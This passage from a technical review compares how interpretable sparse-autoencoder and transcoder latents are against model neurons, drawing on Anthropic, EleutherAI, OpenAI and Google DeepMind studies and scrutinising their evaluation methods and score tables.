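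This rules out the idea that most latents are copies of single neurons. It is weaker evidence that no neuron responds to the same thing, because a correlation also falls when one unit fires much more often than the other. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a neuron fires on a larger fraction $q$ that includes every one of the latent's tokens. If both units are simply on or off, their correlation is

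$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.1$, the correlation is only 0.03, even though the neuron fires on every token where the latent fires. For a rare latent, $r$ drops below 0.3 once the neuron fires on about eleven times as many tokens as the latent. Real activations vary in strength, so a neuron that fires most strongly on the latent's tokens can have a higher correlation. A small group of neurons could also reproduce a latent that none of them matches alone.

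The correlation test also doesn't show which kind of unit is easier to understand. A random direction in the residual stream would probably correlate weakly with every neuron too. But Cunningham and colleagues found that random directions scored well below latents in the early layers of Pythia-70M. Neurons that match no latent could also still have clear meanings.

### Scores for random latents and neurons

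Templeton and colleagues therefore compared interpretability directly. They first read examples for 50 randomly chosen latents and 50 randomly chosen neurons. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable to them and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues had hidden from their rater which units were latents, but Templeton and colleagues mention no such precaution.

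The paper's automated comparison used 100 latents and 100 MLP neurons, chosen at random. It followed the procedure of Bricken and colleagues, but with Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude 2 as both explainer and scorer. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. The paper shows the scores in a chart and does not state either group's average in the text.

The sample size allows a rough estimate of the smallest gap that would count as significant. If the scores in both groups have the same standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

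$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 0.14\,s$$

By the usual standard, a difference of about $0.28\,s$ is enough to be statistically significant. If the scores followed bell curves that far apart, a random latent would outscore a random neuron only about 58% of the time. So "significantly" could describe a small gap or a large one.

The score also has the limits of the procedure that produces it. Many latents scored close to zero under that procedure once random text received its natural weight. The latents and neurons also came from different parts of Sonnet, the latents from the residual stream and the neurons from the MLPs.

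Templeton and colleagues did not repeat the output-token test with Sonnet's neurons, but they did force selected latents to be active and observe the effect on Sonnet's answers. For example, when they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the latent affects the output, but it does not help measure the gap without a matching experiment on neurons.

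### How specific are the activations?

Templeton and colleagues also used Opus to rate specificity, meaning how reliably the described concept is present when a unit fires. Opus read passages with the active text highlighted and rated each on a four-point scale.

| Rating | How the description relates to the passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
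| 2 | loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | a clean match for the highlighted text |

Random latents were significantly more specific than random neurons from the previous layer, though the values again appear only in a chart. This result is useful because the task differs from predicting activations token by token. A scorer can recognise that a passage fits a description without being able to predict which tokens the unit fires on.

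However, the rating uses only text on which the unit is active, so it does not test sensitivity, meaning whether the unit fires on all the text that fits its description. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about each concept. Without this test, a description that is too broad can get a good rating even if it also fits a lot of text on which the unit is inactive. Such ratings probably help neurons at least as much as latents, since explainers tend to write vague descriptions for units with mixed examples, so they are unlikely to explain the latents' lead.

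A latent's specificity also depends on how strongly it is active. Templeton and colleagues examined about 1,000 activations of each of four latents that they had picked for their clear meanings. The strongest activations matched the latents' descriptions closely, and weaker ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires most strongly on references to the bridge, but also fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

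A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming latents after their strongest examples creates a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They add that rounding weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

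If weak activations are the least interpretable part of a latent, the same may be true of a neuron, so removing weak activations could raise the neurons' scores too. The specificity comparison in Sonnet does not show how much of the gap this would close, but Ameisen and colleagues tested it.

### How the contrastive evaluation works

Ameisen and colleagues used the sort evaluation and the contrastive evaluation, neither of which needs a written description. Anthropic developed the contrastive evaluation after its researchers noticed that latents often fired on one text and not on another for no apparent reason. For instance, a "flower" latent might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not on a description of another. Either the latent did not capture the concept precisely or the researchers had misunderstood the latent.

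The evaluation has five steps:

1. Researchers compile a list of concepts. Anthropic's list ranges from photosynthesis and the number 7 to a cake recipe and pretending to like food.
2. A language model writes two sentences for each concept. One involves the concept, and the other leaves it out but otherwise stays as close as possible in content, wording and structure.
3. The model under study processes both sentences, and the researchers look for units that are active on one and silent on the other.
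4. A judge model receives passages that activate one of these units, with the most active tokens and their activations, followed by the two sentences.
5. The judge picks the sentence that it expects to activate the unit. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

Anthropic averages the results in two ways. The raw average counts every answer equally, while the weighted average gives more influence to cases in which the unit was strongly active:

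$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{a_{\max}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a_i$ is the unit's activation on the sentence that activated it, and $a_{\max}$ is its highest activation in the dictionary's training data. Suppose the judge is right in two cases with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and wrong in two with weights of 0.1 each. The raw average is 0.50, but the weighted average is $1.4/1.6 \approx 0.88$. A unit with a clear meaning at high activation and none at low activation therefore scores much higher on the weighted average.

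Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores like those for Sonnet depend on the explainer. A test without descriptions avoids this problem. Latents beat neurons both with and without descriptions, so a poor explainer is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

The contrastive evaluation covers only units that distinguish at least one pair of sentences, so it does not test a random sample. The judge's instructions also describe each unit as activating for a specific concept. This is misleading for polysemantic units and may lead the judge to pick one theme when the examples contain several.

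Anthropic also chose its tests by training autoencoders of different sizes and for different lengths of time, then keeping the tests whose scores tended to improve as the training loss fell. Its researchers reasoned from earlier experience that a lower loss means better latents. Better scores for larger dictionaries therefore partly result from this selection. The selection did not involve neurons, so it does not favour latents over neurons as directly, but it also does not show that the tests suit both equally well.

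### Why neurons need a threshold

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model and Haiku. The latents of these transcoders can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. They compared them with two baselines, per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each layer, and the model's own neurons. For the neuron baseline, they set every neuron whose activation was below a threshold to zero, scored only the neurons that remained, and repeated this for a range of thresholds.

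This comparison is more closely matched than the one in Sonnet, because neurons and transcoder latents both read the residual stream and help produce the MLPs' outputs. The difference in scores therefore no longer comes from describing different parts of the network.

The thresholds are necessary because a neuron's score depends on how much of its activity the test includes. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, so discarding more of their weaker activity would raise their scores. An extreme threshold might leave each neuron with only a few very strong activations that share an obvious theme. The neurons would look interpretable, but the remaining activations would reproduce almost none of the MLP's output.

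One way to make the comparison fair is to give both sides the same number of active units per token. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents. An average of 88 were active on each token, or about five for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP. With so few active latents, the dictionary's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. To be equally sparse, neurons would also have to be limited to about five per layer. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the model spreads each concept over many neurons, five neurons would capture little of what a layer does.

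Without matching, a difference in the number of active units could also distort the contrastive evaluation, which needs units that are active on one sentence and inactive on a nearly identical one. A neuron that is slightly active almost everywhere may cross zero after a trivial change in wording, which the judge could not predict. A threshold removes many such cases.

### Transcoders against thresholded neurons

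Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on all metrics (reconstruction error, the number of active units, and the two interpretability scores). They also found that both did substantially better than the best trade-offs available to thresholded neurons. The gap therefore persists when neurons are made sparse by thresholding, which the 2023 comparisons had not established for MLP neurons.

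On interpretability alone, the neurons matched the smallest dictionaries, which had 300,000 latents. They did so at roughly the threshold that Ameisen and colleagues mark in their charts as the point above which neurons begin to look interpretable, as measured by the sort and contrastive evaluations. Since the transcoders had the better overall trade-off, neurons at that threshold must be less accurate or less sparse. In this study, the gap is best understood as a difference in how much of the model's computation one can keep at a given level of interpretability.

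This trade-off also matters for the transcoders' intended use. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the outputs of a model's MLPs with those of the transcoders and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. In the 18-layer model, it did for 50% of tokens with the largest dictionary. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

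The charts for this replacement test compare thresholded neurons with both kinds of transcoder on next-token agreement and on the difference between the predicted probabilities. They cover dictionaries of up to 10 million latents, the range trained for the 18-layer model. For the sort and contrastive scores, the text gives only the overall ranking, with no average for any kind of unit and no separate description of the neurons' results in Haiku. The finding is therefore better supported for the smaller model.

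The neuron baseline may also be weaker than it could have been. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same threshold to all neurons, although a typical activation may be much higher for one neuron than for another. A neuron's influence also depends on the weights that carry its activation into the residual stream. The transcoders' training takes this into account, because the sparsity penalty depends on each latent's activation multiplied by the length of its output vector:

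$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of latent $i$ in layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains its output weights for all the layers it writes to, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The threshold for neurons depends only on activation, so it can discard a neuron with a low activation and large output weights, and keep one that fires strongly but has little effect. A threshold on the product of activation and output weights might have preserved more of the MLP's output with the same number of neurons.

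Cross-layer transcoders outperform per-layer ones partly because they are larger. A cross-layer latent needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, so in an 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder has about nine times as many output weights as a per-layer one with the same number of latents. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders were better on some metrics and only comparable on others. This does not affect the comparison with neurons, which both kinds of transcoder outperformed.

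Even where latents outscore neurons, some latents have more than one meaning. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball, several of the latents involved were polysemantic. One responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers still rely heavily on their own judgement to decide what latents mean, and generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones.

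### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the comparisons on Sonnet, Haiku or the 18-layer model because they do not have the weights or the dictionaries. Anthropic also does not disclose Sonnet's size, so readers cannot work out how many neurons the correlation test covered or whether the gap grows with model size.

Outsiders can apply the methods to other models. Ameisen and colleagues published guidance for training cross-layer transcoders, including estimates of training time for Google's open Gemma 2 models. On one Nvidia H100 processor, a dictionary of 2 million latents would take roughly 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model, and one of 5 million latents would take about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. In a 2026 study, researchers also used the sort evaluation on Gemma 3, another open model. Such work can show whether the pattern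 holds in other models, but it cannot confirm the scores that Anthropic reported for its own.

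## How large is the gap in open-weight models?

EleutherAI has published measurements of the gap for two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. The median latent scored 0.11 to 0.30 higher than the median neuron, on scales where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The measurements come from the paper in which Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing.

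The comparison is a side result, confined to one table in an appendix and a few lines of the main text. In the abstract on EleutherAI's website, Paulo and colleagues conclude that latents are "much more interpretable than neurons", even sparse ones. They dropped that claim from the end of the abstract when they published the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, but kept the table in the appendix.

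### Neurons that compete for 32 places

Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparse before scoring them. On each token, they kept only the $k$ most active neurons and set the rest to zero:

$$\tilde a_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest activations on the token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They did this once with $k = 32$ and once with $k = 256$. For example, if a layer has five neurons with activations of 0.9, 0.2, 3.1, 1.4 and 0.5, and $k = 2$, only the 3.1 and the 1.4 remain. The neuron at 0.9 counts as silent, although it would count as active on a token where the others had lower activations.

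Whether a top-k neuron is active therefore depends partly on the other neurons, which its description does not cover. This probably lowers the neurons' scores a little. Some dictionaries have the same handicap because they also keep only the most active latents on each token. EleutherAI's dictionary for Llama is of this kind, as the title of Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* indicates. (Neuronpedia is a website for browsing latents.)

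Keeping only the top 32 neurons shares one weakness with the common threshold that Ameisen and colleagues used to make neurons sparse. A neuron whose activations are always small may never reach the top 32, and then it has no active passages to describe. The neurons that get a score are likely to be those with large activations.

With $k = 32$, the neurons are about as sparse as the latents. Paulo and colleagues report that the average number of active latents per token in the Gemma dictionaries ranges from 30 to 66 across layers with 131,000 latents per layer, and from 32 to 69 with 16,000.

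An equal number of active units per token doesn't mean that each unit fires equally often, because the totals differ. MLPs in models of this size typically have about 14,000 neurons per layer. With 32 active at a time, the average neuron fires on

$$\frac{32}{14{,}000} \approx 0.23\% \text{ of tokens.}$$

The smaller dictionary has about 39 active latents per token, averaged over the layers, so its average latent fires on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.03% for the larger dictionary. If the neurons are MLP neurons, the smaller dictionary is closer to them in sparsity, although the larger one scores higher.

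### The scores

Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, both wrote and scored the explanations. The paper's standard test uses 200 passages per unit, half of which activate the unit. Each cell below gives the median and then the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the units.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents per layer | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
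| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents per layer | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top-32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top-256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
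| Llama 3.1 8B, top-256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| Randomly initialised dictionary | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

A detection score of 0.74 means that the scorer classified 148 of 200 test passages correctly. For the median top-32 neuron in Gemma, it classified 118 correctly. In Llama, it classified 166 correctly for the median latent of the residual-stream dictionary and 106 for the median neuron. Guessing would get about 100 right.

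Since guessing already earns half the marks, raw scores make the two kinds of unit look more alike than they are. A simple rescaling sets chance to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2s - 1$$

$s'$ can be read as the share of passages the scorer reliably labels correctly, if it labels the rest at random. For the median latent of Gemma's larger dictionary, a fuzzing score of 0.76 becomes an $s'$ of 0.52. The scorer would reliably label 52% of passages correctly and get half of the remaining 48% right by chance, which gives 76% in total. For the median top-32 neuron, it would reliably label only 24% correctly.

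The next table compares each dictionary with the top-32 neurons of the same model. The rescaled gap is in brackets, and the last two columns show where the interquartile ranges of latents and neurons overlap.

| Dictionary | Fuzzing gap | Detection gap | Overlap, fuzzing | Overlap, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.14 (0.28) | 0.15 (0.30) | 0.67–0.70 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.11 (0.22) | 0.11 (0.22) | 0.63–0.70 | 0.59–0.64 |
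| Llama, residual stream | 0.26 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.60) | none | none |
| Llama, MLP output | 0.24 (0.48) | 0.26 (0.52) | none | none |

Ratios of rescaled scores are less reliable than differences. In Llama, the median rescaled detection score is 0.66 for latents and 0.06 for neurons, a ratio of 11. But the neurons' raw median of 0.53 is rounded, and with rounding alone the true ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 13.

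In Gemma, the ranges overlap, so many neurons outscore some latents. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with the reported median and interquartile range, a random latent from the larger dictionary would outscore a random top-32 neuron about 78% of the time on fuzzing and 79% on detection. For the smaller dictionary, the figures would be about 72% and 74%.

The same calculation gives 97% or more for Llama's residual-stream latents, but this is probably too high. Their median detection score of 0.83 is just below the upper quartile of 0.85 and far above the lower quartile of 0.68, so a bell curve underestimates how many of them score poorly. Still, at least three quarters of these latents score 0.68 or more on detection, while at least three quarters of the neurons score 0.59 or less.

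### How close are the neurons to random?

The two random baselines help interpret the neurons' low scores. Descriptions that belong to no particular unit have a median score close to 0.5, but the middle half of their detection scores ranges from 0.45 to 0.58. Flipping a coin for each of 200 passages would give a range of only about 0.48 to 0.52. The spread may be wider because some unrelated descriptions happen to fit many of the active passages, while others fit mostly inactive ones.

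A score of 0.57 or 0.58 is weak evidence that a description captures anything about a particular unit, since a quarter of the random descriptions score at least that high. The median neuron in Llama scores lower than that on both tests, while the median top-32 neuron in Gemma scores slightly higher.

The randomly initialised dictionary has the form of a sparse autoencoder and keeps only the most active latents, but it is untrained, so its latents read random directions. On a trained model, its median scores are only 0.55 and 0.54. Sparsity alone is evidently not enough for high scores, so the latents' lead over neurons must come mainly from the directions they learn in training. Heap and colleagues tested the reverse case, with trained dictionaries on random models.

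The untrained dictionary can also serve as a baseline. Gemma's larger trained dictionary scores 0.21 higher than it on fuzzing and 0.20 higher on detection, while the top-32 neurons score 0.07 and 0.05 higher. The neurons' gain over random directions is thus about a third of the trained latents' gain on fuzzing, and a quarter on detection.

Llama's top-32 neurons score the same as the untrained dictionary on fuzzing and 0.01 lower on detection. However, the two random baselines probably come from Gemma, because the same numbers appear beside experiments on Gemma's larger dictionary. An untrained dictionary for Llama might score somewhat differently.

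Paulo and colleagues write that neurons become more interpretable when made sparser. The table has no row for neurons without a limit on how many are active, so the printed evidence for this comes from reducing the number of active neurons from 256 to 32. The reduction raises the medians by 0.03 and 0.02 in Gemma. In Llama, it raises the fuzzing median by 0.01 and leaves the detection median unchanged.

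### Which neurons, and how many?

The paper never specifies which activations it means by "neurons". They could be MLP neurons, as in the work by Bills and colleagues that it builds on, or residual-stream channels. MLP neurons seem more likely, because the introduction discusses polysemantic neurons in that sense.

This ambiguity matters because channels are the weaker baseline. In Pythia-70M, channels scored no better than random directions, and Llama's neurons show the same pattern here. That would make sense if Llama's neurons were channels, but Gemma's neurons clearly beat the untrained dictionary, and the paper gives no sign of using different kinds of neuron in the two models. If both sets are channels, the table contains no evidence about MLP neurons.

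The location of the dictionaries is a smaller problem. For Llama, replacing the residual-stream dictionary with one trained on MLP outputs narrows the gap by only 0.02 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. So even if the neurons come from the MLP, the difference in location accounts for little of the latents' lead. Paulo and colleagues report that residual-stream latents score higher than MLP latents in Gemma too, but the table has no row for Gemma's MLP dictionaries.

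Nor does the paper state which layers or how many units each row covers. The row for Gemma's larger dictionary matches the results of the paper's main test set of more than 500 latents, so it presumably uses that set. The number of neurons is unknown, but it would have to be very small to threaten the result. With only 100 units in each group and roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard error of the difference between the medians for fuzzing in Gemma would be

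$$1.25\sqrt{\frac{0.14^2}{100} + \frac{0.12^2}{100}} \approx 0.023$$

where 0.14 and 0.12 are the standard deviations implied by the interquartile ranges. The gap of 0.14 is about six times as large. The choice of layers is harder to dismiss, because a larger sample does not correct for a comparison between different depths.

Excluding rare latents may also bias the comparison. A unit needs 140 active passages to get a score if the 40 used to write its description don't overlap with the 100 used to test it. In the sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of latents in Gemma's larger dictionary fired no more than 200 times, as did about 10% in the smaller one. If rare latents were much harder to describe, leaving them out would inflate the dictionaries' scores.

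One result suggests that this effect is small. When Paulo and colleagues used text closer to the larger dictionary's training data, the share of such rarely active latents fell from 30% to 15%, so more latents had enough examples. The median detection score rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76.

The choice of explainer could also bias the comparison between latents and neurons. Human-written explanations of 100 latents had median scores of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as explanations written by Llama 3.1 70B. A better explainer is therefore unlikely to raise the latents' scores much. Paulo and colleagues did not report such a test for neurons, whose scores may rise more because neurons are more often polysemantic.

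### Why is the gap larger in Llama?

The gap is about twice as large in Llama as in Gemma when measured with the residual-stream dictionary for Llama and the larger dictionary for Gemma. The latents' scores account for only part of this difference, so better dictionaries don't fully explain it.

| From Gemma to Llama | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the median latent | +0.05 | +0.09 |
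| Change in the median top-32 neuron | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Change in the gap | +0.12 | +0.15 |

Lower neuron scores account for more than half of the change on fuzzing and two fifths of the change on detection. Neuron scores do not depend on a dictionary's width, its training data or the skill of the people who trained it.

For the latents, the paper allows a rough estimate of two contributions, the first of which is dictionary width. Widening Gemma's dictionaries from 16,000 to 131,000 latents, or three doublings, raised the medians by 0.03 and 0.04, about 0.01 per doubling. Llama's dictionaries are twice as wide as the larger Gemma ones, which would add another 0.01 if the trend continued.

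This estimate assumes that they have 262,000 latents. A list of dictionaries in the paper's appendix gives 65,000, but the table of scores and the statement on released data give 262,000. Neuronpedia also lists 262,000 latents for EleutherAI's Llama dictionary for MLP outputs at layer 23. The larger figure is almost certainly right for that dictionary and probably right for the one trained on the residual stream. The 65,000 may refer to an earlier set. If it is correct, Gemma's dictionaries would have more latents than Llama's, and width could not help to explain Llama's higher scores.

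The other contribution is how closely the test text matches the dictionary's training text. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on RedPajama-v2, a web-text dataset that EleutherAI had also used to train the Llama dictionaries. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma dictionaries on different data. Using text closer to their training data raised Gemma's median detection score by 0.02, so Llama's latents might get a similar advantage from their better match.

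Together, these two estimates account for about 0.03 of the 0.09 difference in the latents' detection scores. The rest could come from the training method, the layers or the models themselves. The layers are a plausible cause because scores in Gemma's earliest layers were lower than in the rest of the model. If Gemma's figures include early layers and Llama's come only from layer 23, Llama's latents would have an advantage unrelated to dictionary quality.

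The upper quartile is the same in Gemma's larger dictionary and both Llama dictionaries, at 0.86 for fuzzing and 0.85 for detection. Llama scores higher only at the median and the lower quartile. Better training could produce this pattern, but so could dropping layers or latents that perform poorly.

The lower neuron scores in Llama are harder to explain. Llama may spread its features over more neurons than Gemma does, which would make each neuron more polysemantic. But different choices of layer could also lower the scores, and the paper doesn't test which explanation is right. Scoring neurons from both models at several comparable depths would be a simple check.

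Llama's neurons score so close to chance that the gap can hardly widen unless the latents improve. On detection, the median latent scores 0.33 above chance and the gap is 0.30, about 90% of what it would be if the neurons scored at chance. In Gemma, the median latent in the larger dictionary scores 0.24 above chance and the gap is 0.15, or about 60% of that maximum.

### A better dictionary can matter almost as much

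EleutherAI later used the same pipeline to compare kinds of dictionary. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) scored sparse autoencoders and transcoders in four small open-weight models, but did not score neurons. The introduction repeats the earlier finding that latents outscore top-k neurons. It describes those neurons as the most active "in a layer", which could equally mean MLP neurons or residual-stream channels.

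The study is still relevant to the size of the gap, because it measures how much a latent's score depends on what the dictionary reads. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoders on MLP outputs, so both kinds of dictionary have the same target and only their inputs differ. The study also introduces skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

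The first term contains the latents, of which TopK keeps only the $k$ most active. The second term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, computes the part of the MLP's output that a single matrix can produce, so the latents don't need to reproduce it.

The study used fuzzing and detection to score about 500 latents per dictionary, with 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it was inactive. The results below are for dictionaries with 32 active latents per token.

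| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.746 | 0.864 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.727 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.772 | 0.857 | 0.717 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.758 | 0.796 |

The skip transcoders score higher than the sparse autoencoders on fuzzing, by about 0.12 in Pythia-160M and by 0.04 in Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia difference is nearly as large as the 0.14 gap between latents and top-32 neurons in Gemma 2 9B. The gap between latents and neurons may therefore be smaller when measured with a sparse autoencoder than with a transcoder on the same model.

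Subtracting Gemma 2 9B's neuron scores from Gemma 2 2B's transcoder scores would not give a valid gap, because the models differ in size and the activations come from different collections of text. One can conclude only that if the neurons in these small models score as poorly as those in the two larger ones, they score further below the transcoders than below the sparse autoencoders.

The test covers ten parts of the activation range, and as activations weaken, descriptions lose accuracy more slowly for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. The transcoders' lead therefore does not come from keeping only the strongest activations. The scorer also wrongly accepts fewer inactive passages for transcoders.

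Skip transcoders also preserve the model's behaviour better than the sparse autoencoders do. When the researchers replaced the MLP's output in Gemma 2 2B with the dictionary's version, prediction loss rose by 0.53% with the skip transcoder and 1.6% with the sparse autoencoder.

The interpretability scores do not cover the shortcut, which has no latents to describe. A skip transcoder could therefore score well if $W_{\text{skip}}$ computed the parts that are hard to describe. But in Pythia-160M, transcoders without a shortcut score 0.854 on fuzzing and 0.787 on detection, only 0.010 and 0.022 below the skip version. Most of the improvement over sparse autoencoders in that model therefore comes from predicting the MLP's output from its input.

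## What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both scored the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on large models, but their main papers on the subject do not directly compare latents with neurons on explanation scores. OpenAI compared latents with residual-stream channels on two other measures. Google DeepMind compared several types of sparse autoencoder with each other and with one untrained dictionary.

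OpenAI's 2023 study by Bills and colleagues scored neurons but not latents. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

### OpenAI's pattern explanations

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The largest had 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead. They ran their explanation tests on dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

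They were concerned that simulation scores are too lenient towards broad descriptions. Their example is a unit that Bills and colleagues had found, which fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore measured two things separately. If $P$ is the set of tokens on which an explanation predicts activity and $A$ is the set on which the unit is active, then

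$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Suppose "stop" occurs 20 times in a text, and a latent activates only on the 8 occurrences that follow "don't" or "can't". The description "the word stop" has a recall of $8/8 = 1$ but a precision of $8/20 = 0.4$.

Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would have been extremely expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced English descriptions with word patterns. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a cheap method that other researchers had developed for neurons. It works as follows:

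1. Take a passage on which the latent fires and find the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation.
2. Replace tokens in this ending with a padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill.
3. Insert a padding token at the beginning to check whether the pattern depends on its position in the text.
4. Combine the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations, and measure recall on another 16.

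For a latent that fires on "don't stop", the passage "Please don't stop" would shrink to "don't stop". Replacing "don't" with padding would keep the latent from firing, so both words would stay in the pattern.

The results vary widely between latents. Gao and colleagues give one example with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Dictionaries with more latents and fewer active per token were generally the easiest to explain. TopK dictionaries, which keep only the most active latents on each token, had more than 1.5 times the recall of ordinary ReLU dictionaries, with slightly lower precision.

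Gao and colleagues report pattern scores only for latents, so the test provides no evidence of a gap between latents and neurons or channels. The explanation scores in their appendix also cover only latents, with 400 chosen at random from each dictionary, and show no clear trend.

Adding neurons to the pattern test would not be straightforward, because the test records whether a unit is active but not how strongly. In a dictionary with 2,048 latents and 512 active per token, the average latent fires on 25% of tokens, so a pattern that matches everything would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.25. With 32 active latents out of 131,072, the same pattern would have a precision of about 0.0002. Gao and colleagues found the 2,048-latent dictionary easy to explain for this reason. A neuron that is slightly active on most text would have the same advantage, so a fair test would have to compare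 neurons and latents that fire equally often.

### Where OpenAI used channels as a baseline

Gao and colleagues did compare latents with residual-stream channels on the sparsity of ablation effects. To ablate a unit is to remove its contribution and see how the model's predictions change. They removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token, at the same position and later ones, over 16 positions in all. If $v$ is the list of all $N$ changes, the measure is

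$$s(v) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sum_j |v_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}\right)^2$$

A low value means the effect is concentrated on a few predictions. With four possible predictions, changes of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give $s = 0.25$, while a change of 3 in all four gives $s = 1$. The value depends on how the effect is distributed, not on its size.

The latents scored 10–14% and the channels 60%. Random numbers from a bell curve would score $2/\pi$, or about 64%, so the effects of removing a channel are spread across the predictions almost as widely as random noise would be. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' results in Pythia-70M, where channels scored no better than random directions on simulation.

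In the other comparison with channels, Gao and colleagues tested whether a dictionary contains units for concepts they expected to find. They compiled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the one with the lowest loss. In GPT-2 small, both ReLU and TopK dictionaries did substantially better than the channels. In GPT-4, the channels had a loss of 0.600, and the dictionaries had a lower loss. (Always answering 50% on a balanced task gives a loss of 0.693.) Taking the best unit favours dictionaries because they have many more units to choose from than the model has channels (GPT-2 small has only 768).

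Neither measure involves a description, and good results on them do not guarantee good explanations. In Gao and colleagues' dictionaries, allowing more latents to be active made the pattern explanations worse but improved the other two measures, until the number of active latents approached the number of channels. Dictionaries for early layers had better pattern explanations, while those for later layers did better on the classification tasks and had sparser effects. The latents' lead over channels is therefore evidence that they are useful units, but it does not show that they would get higher explanation scores than channels, let alone neurons.

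### Google DeepMind's simulation study

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied the simulation method to 154 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, with 1,000 latents from each. Their aim was to check that a new type, the JumpReLU autoencoder, was no harder to interpret than existing ones. In this type, each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta$:

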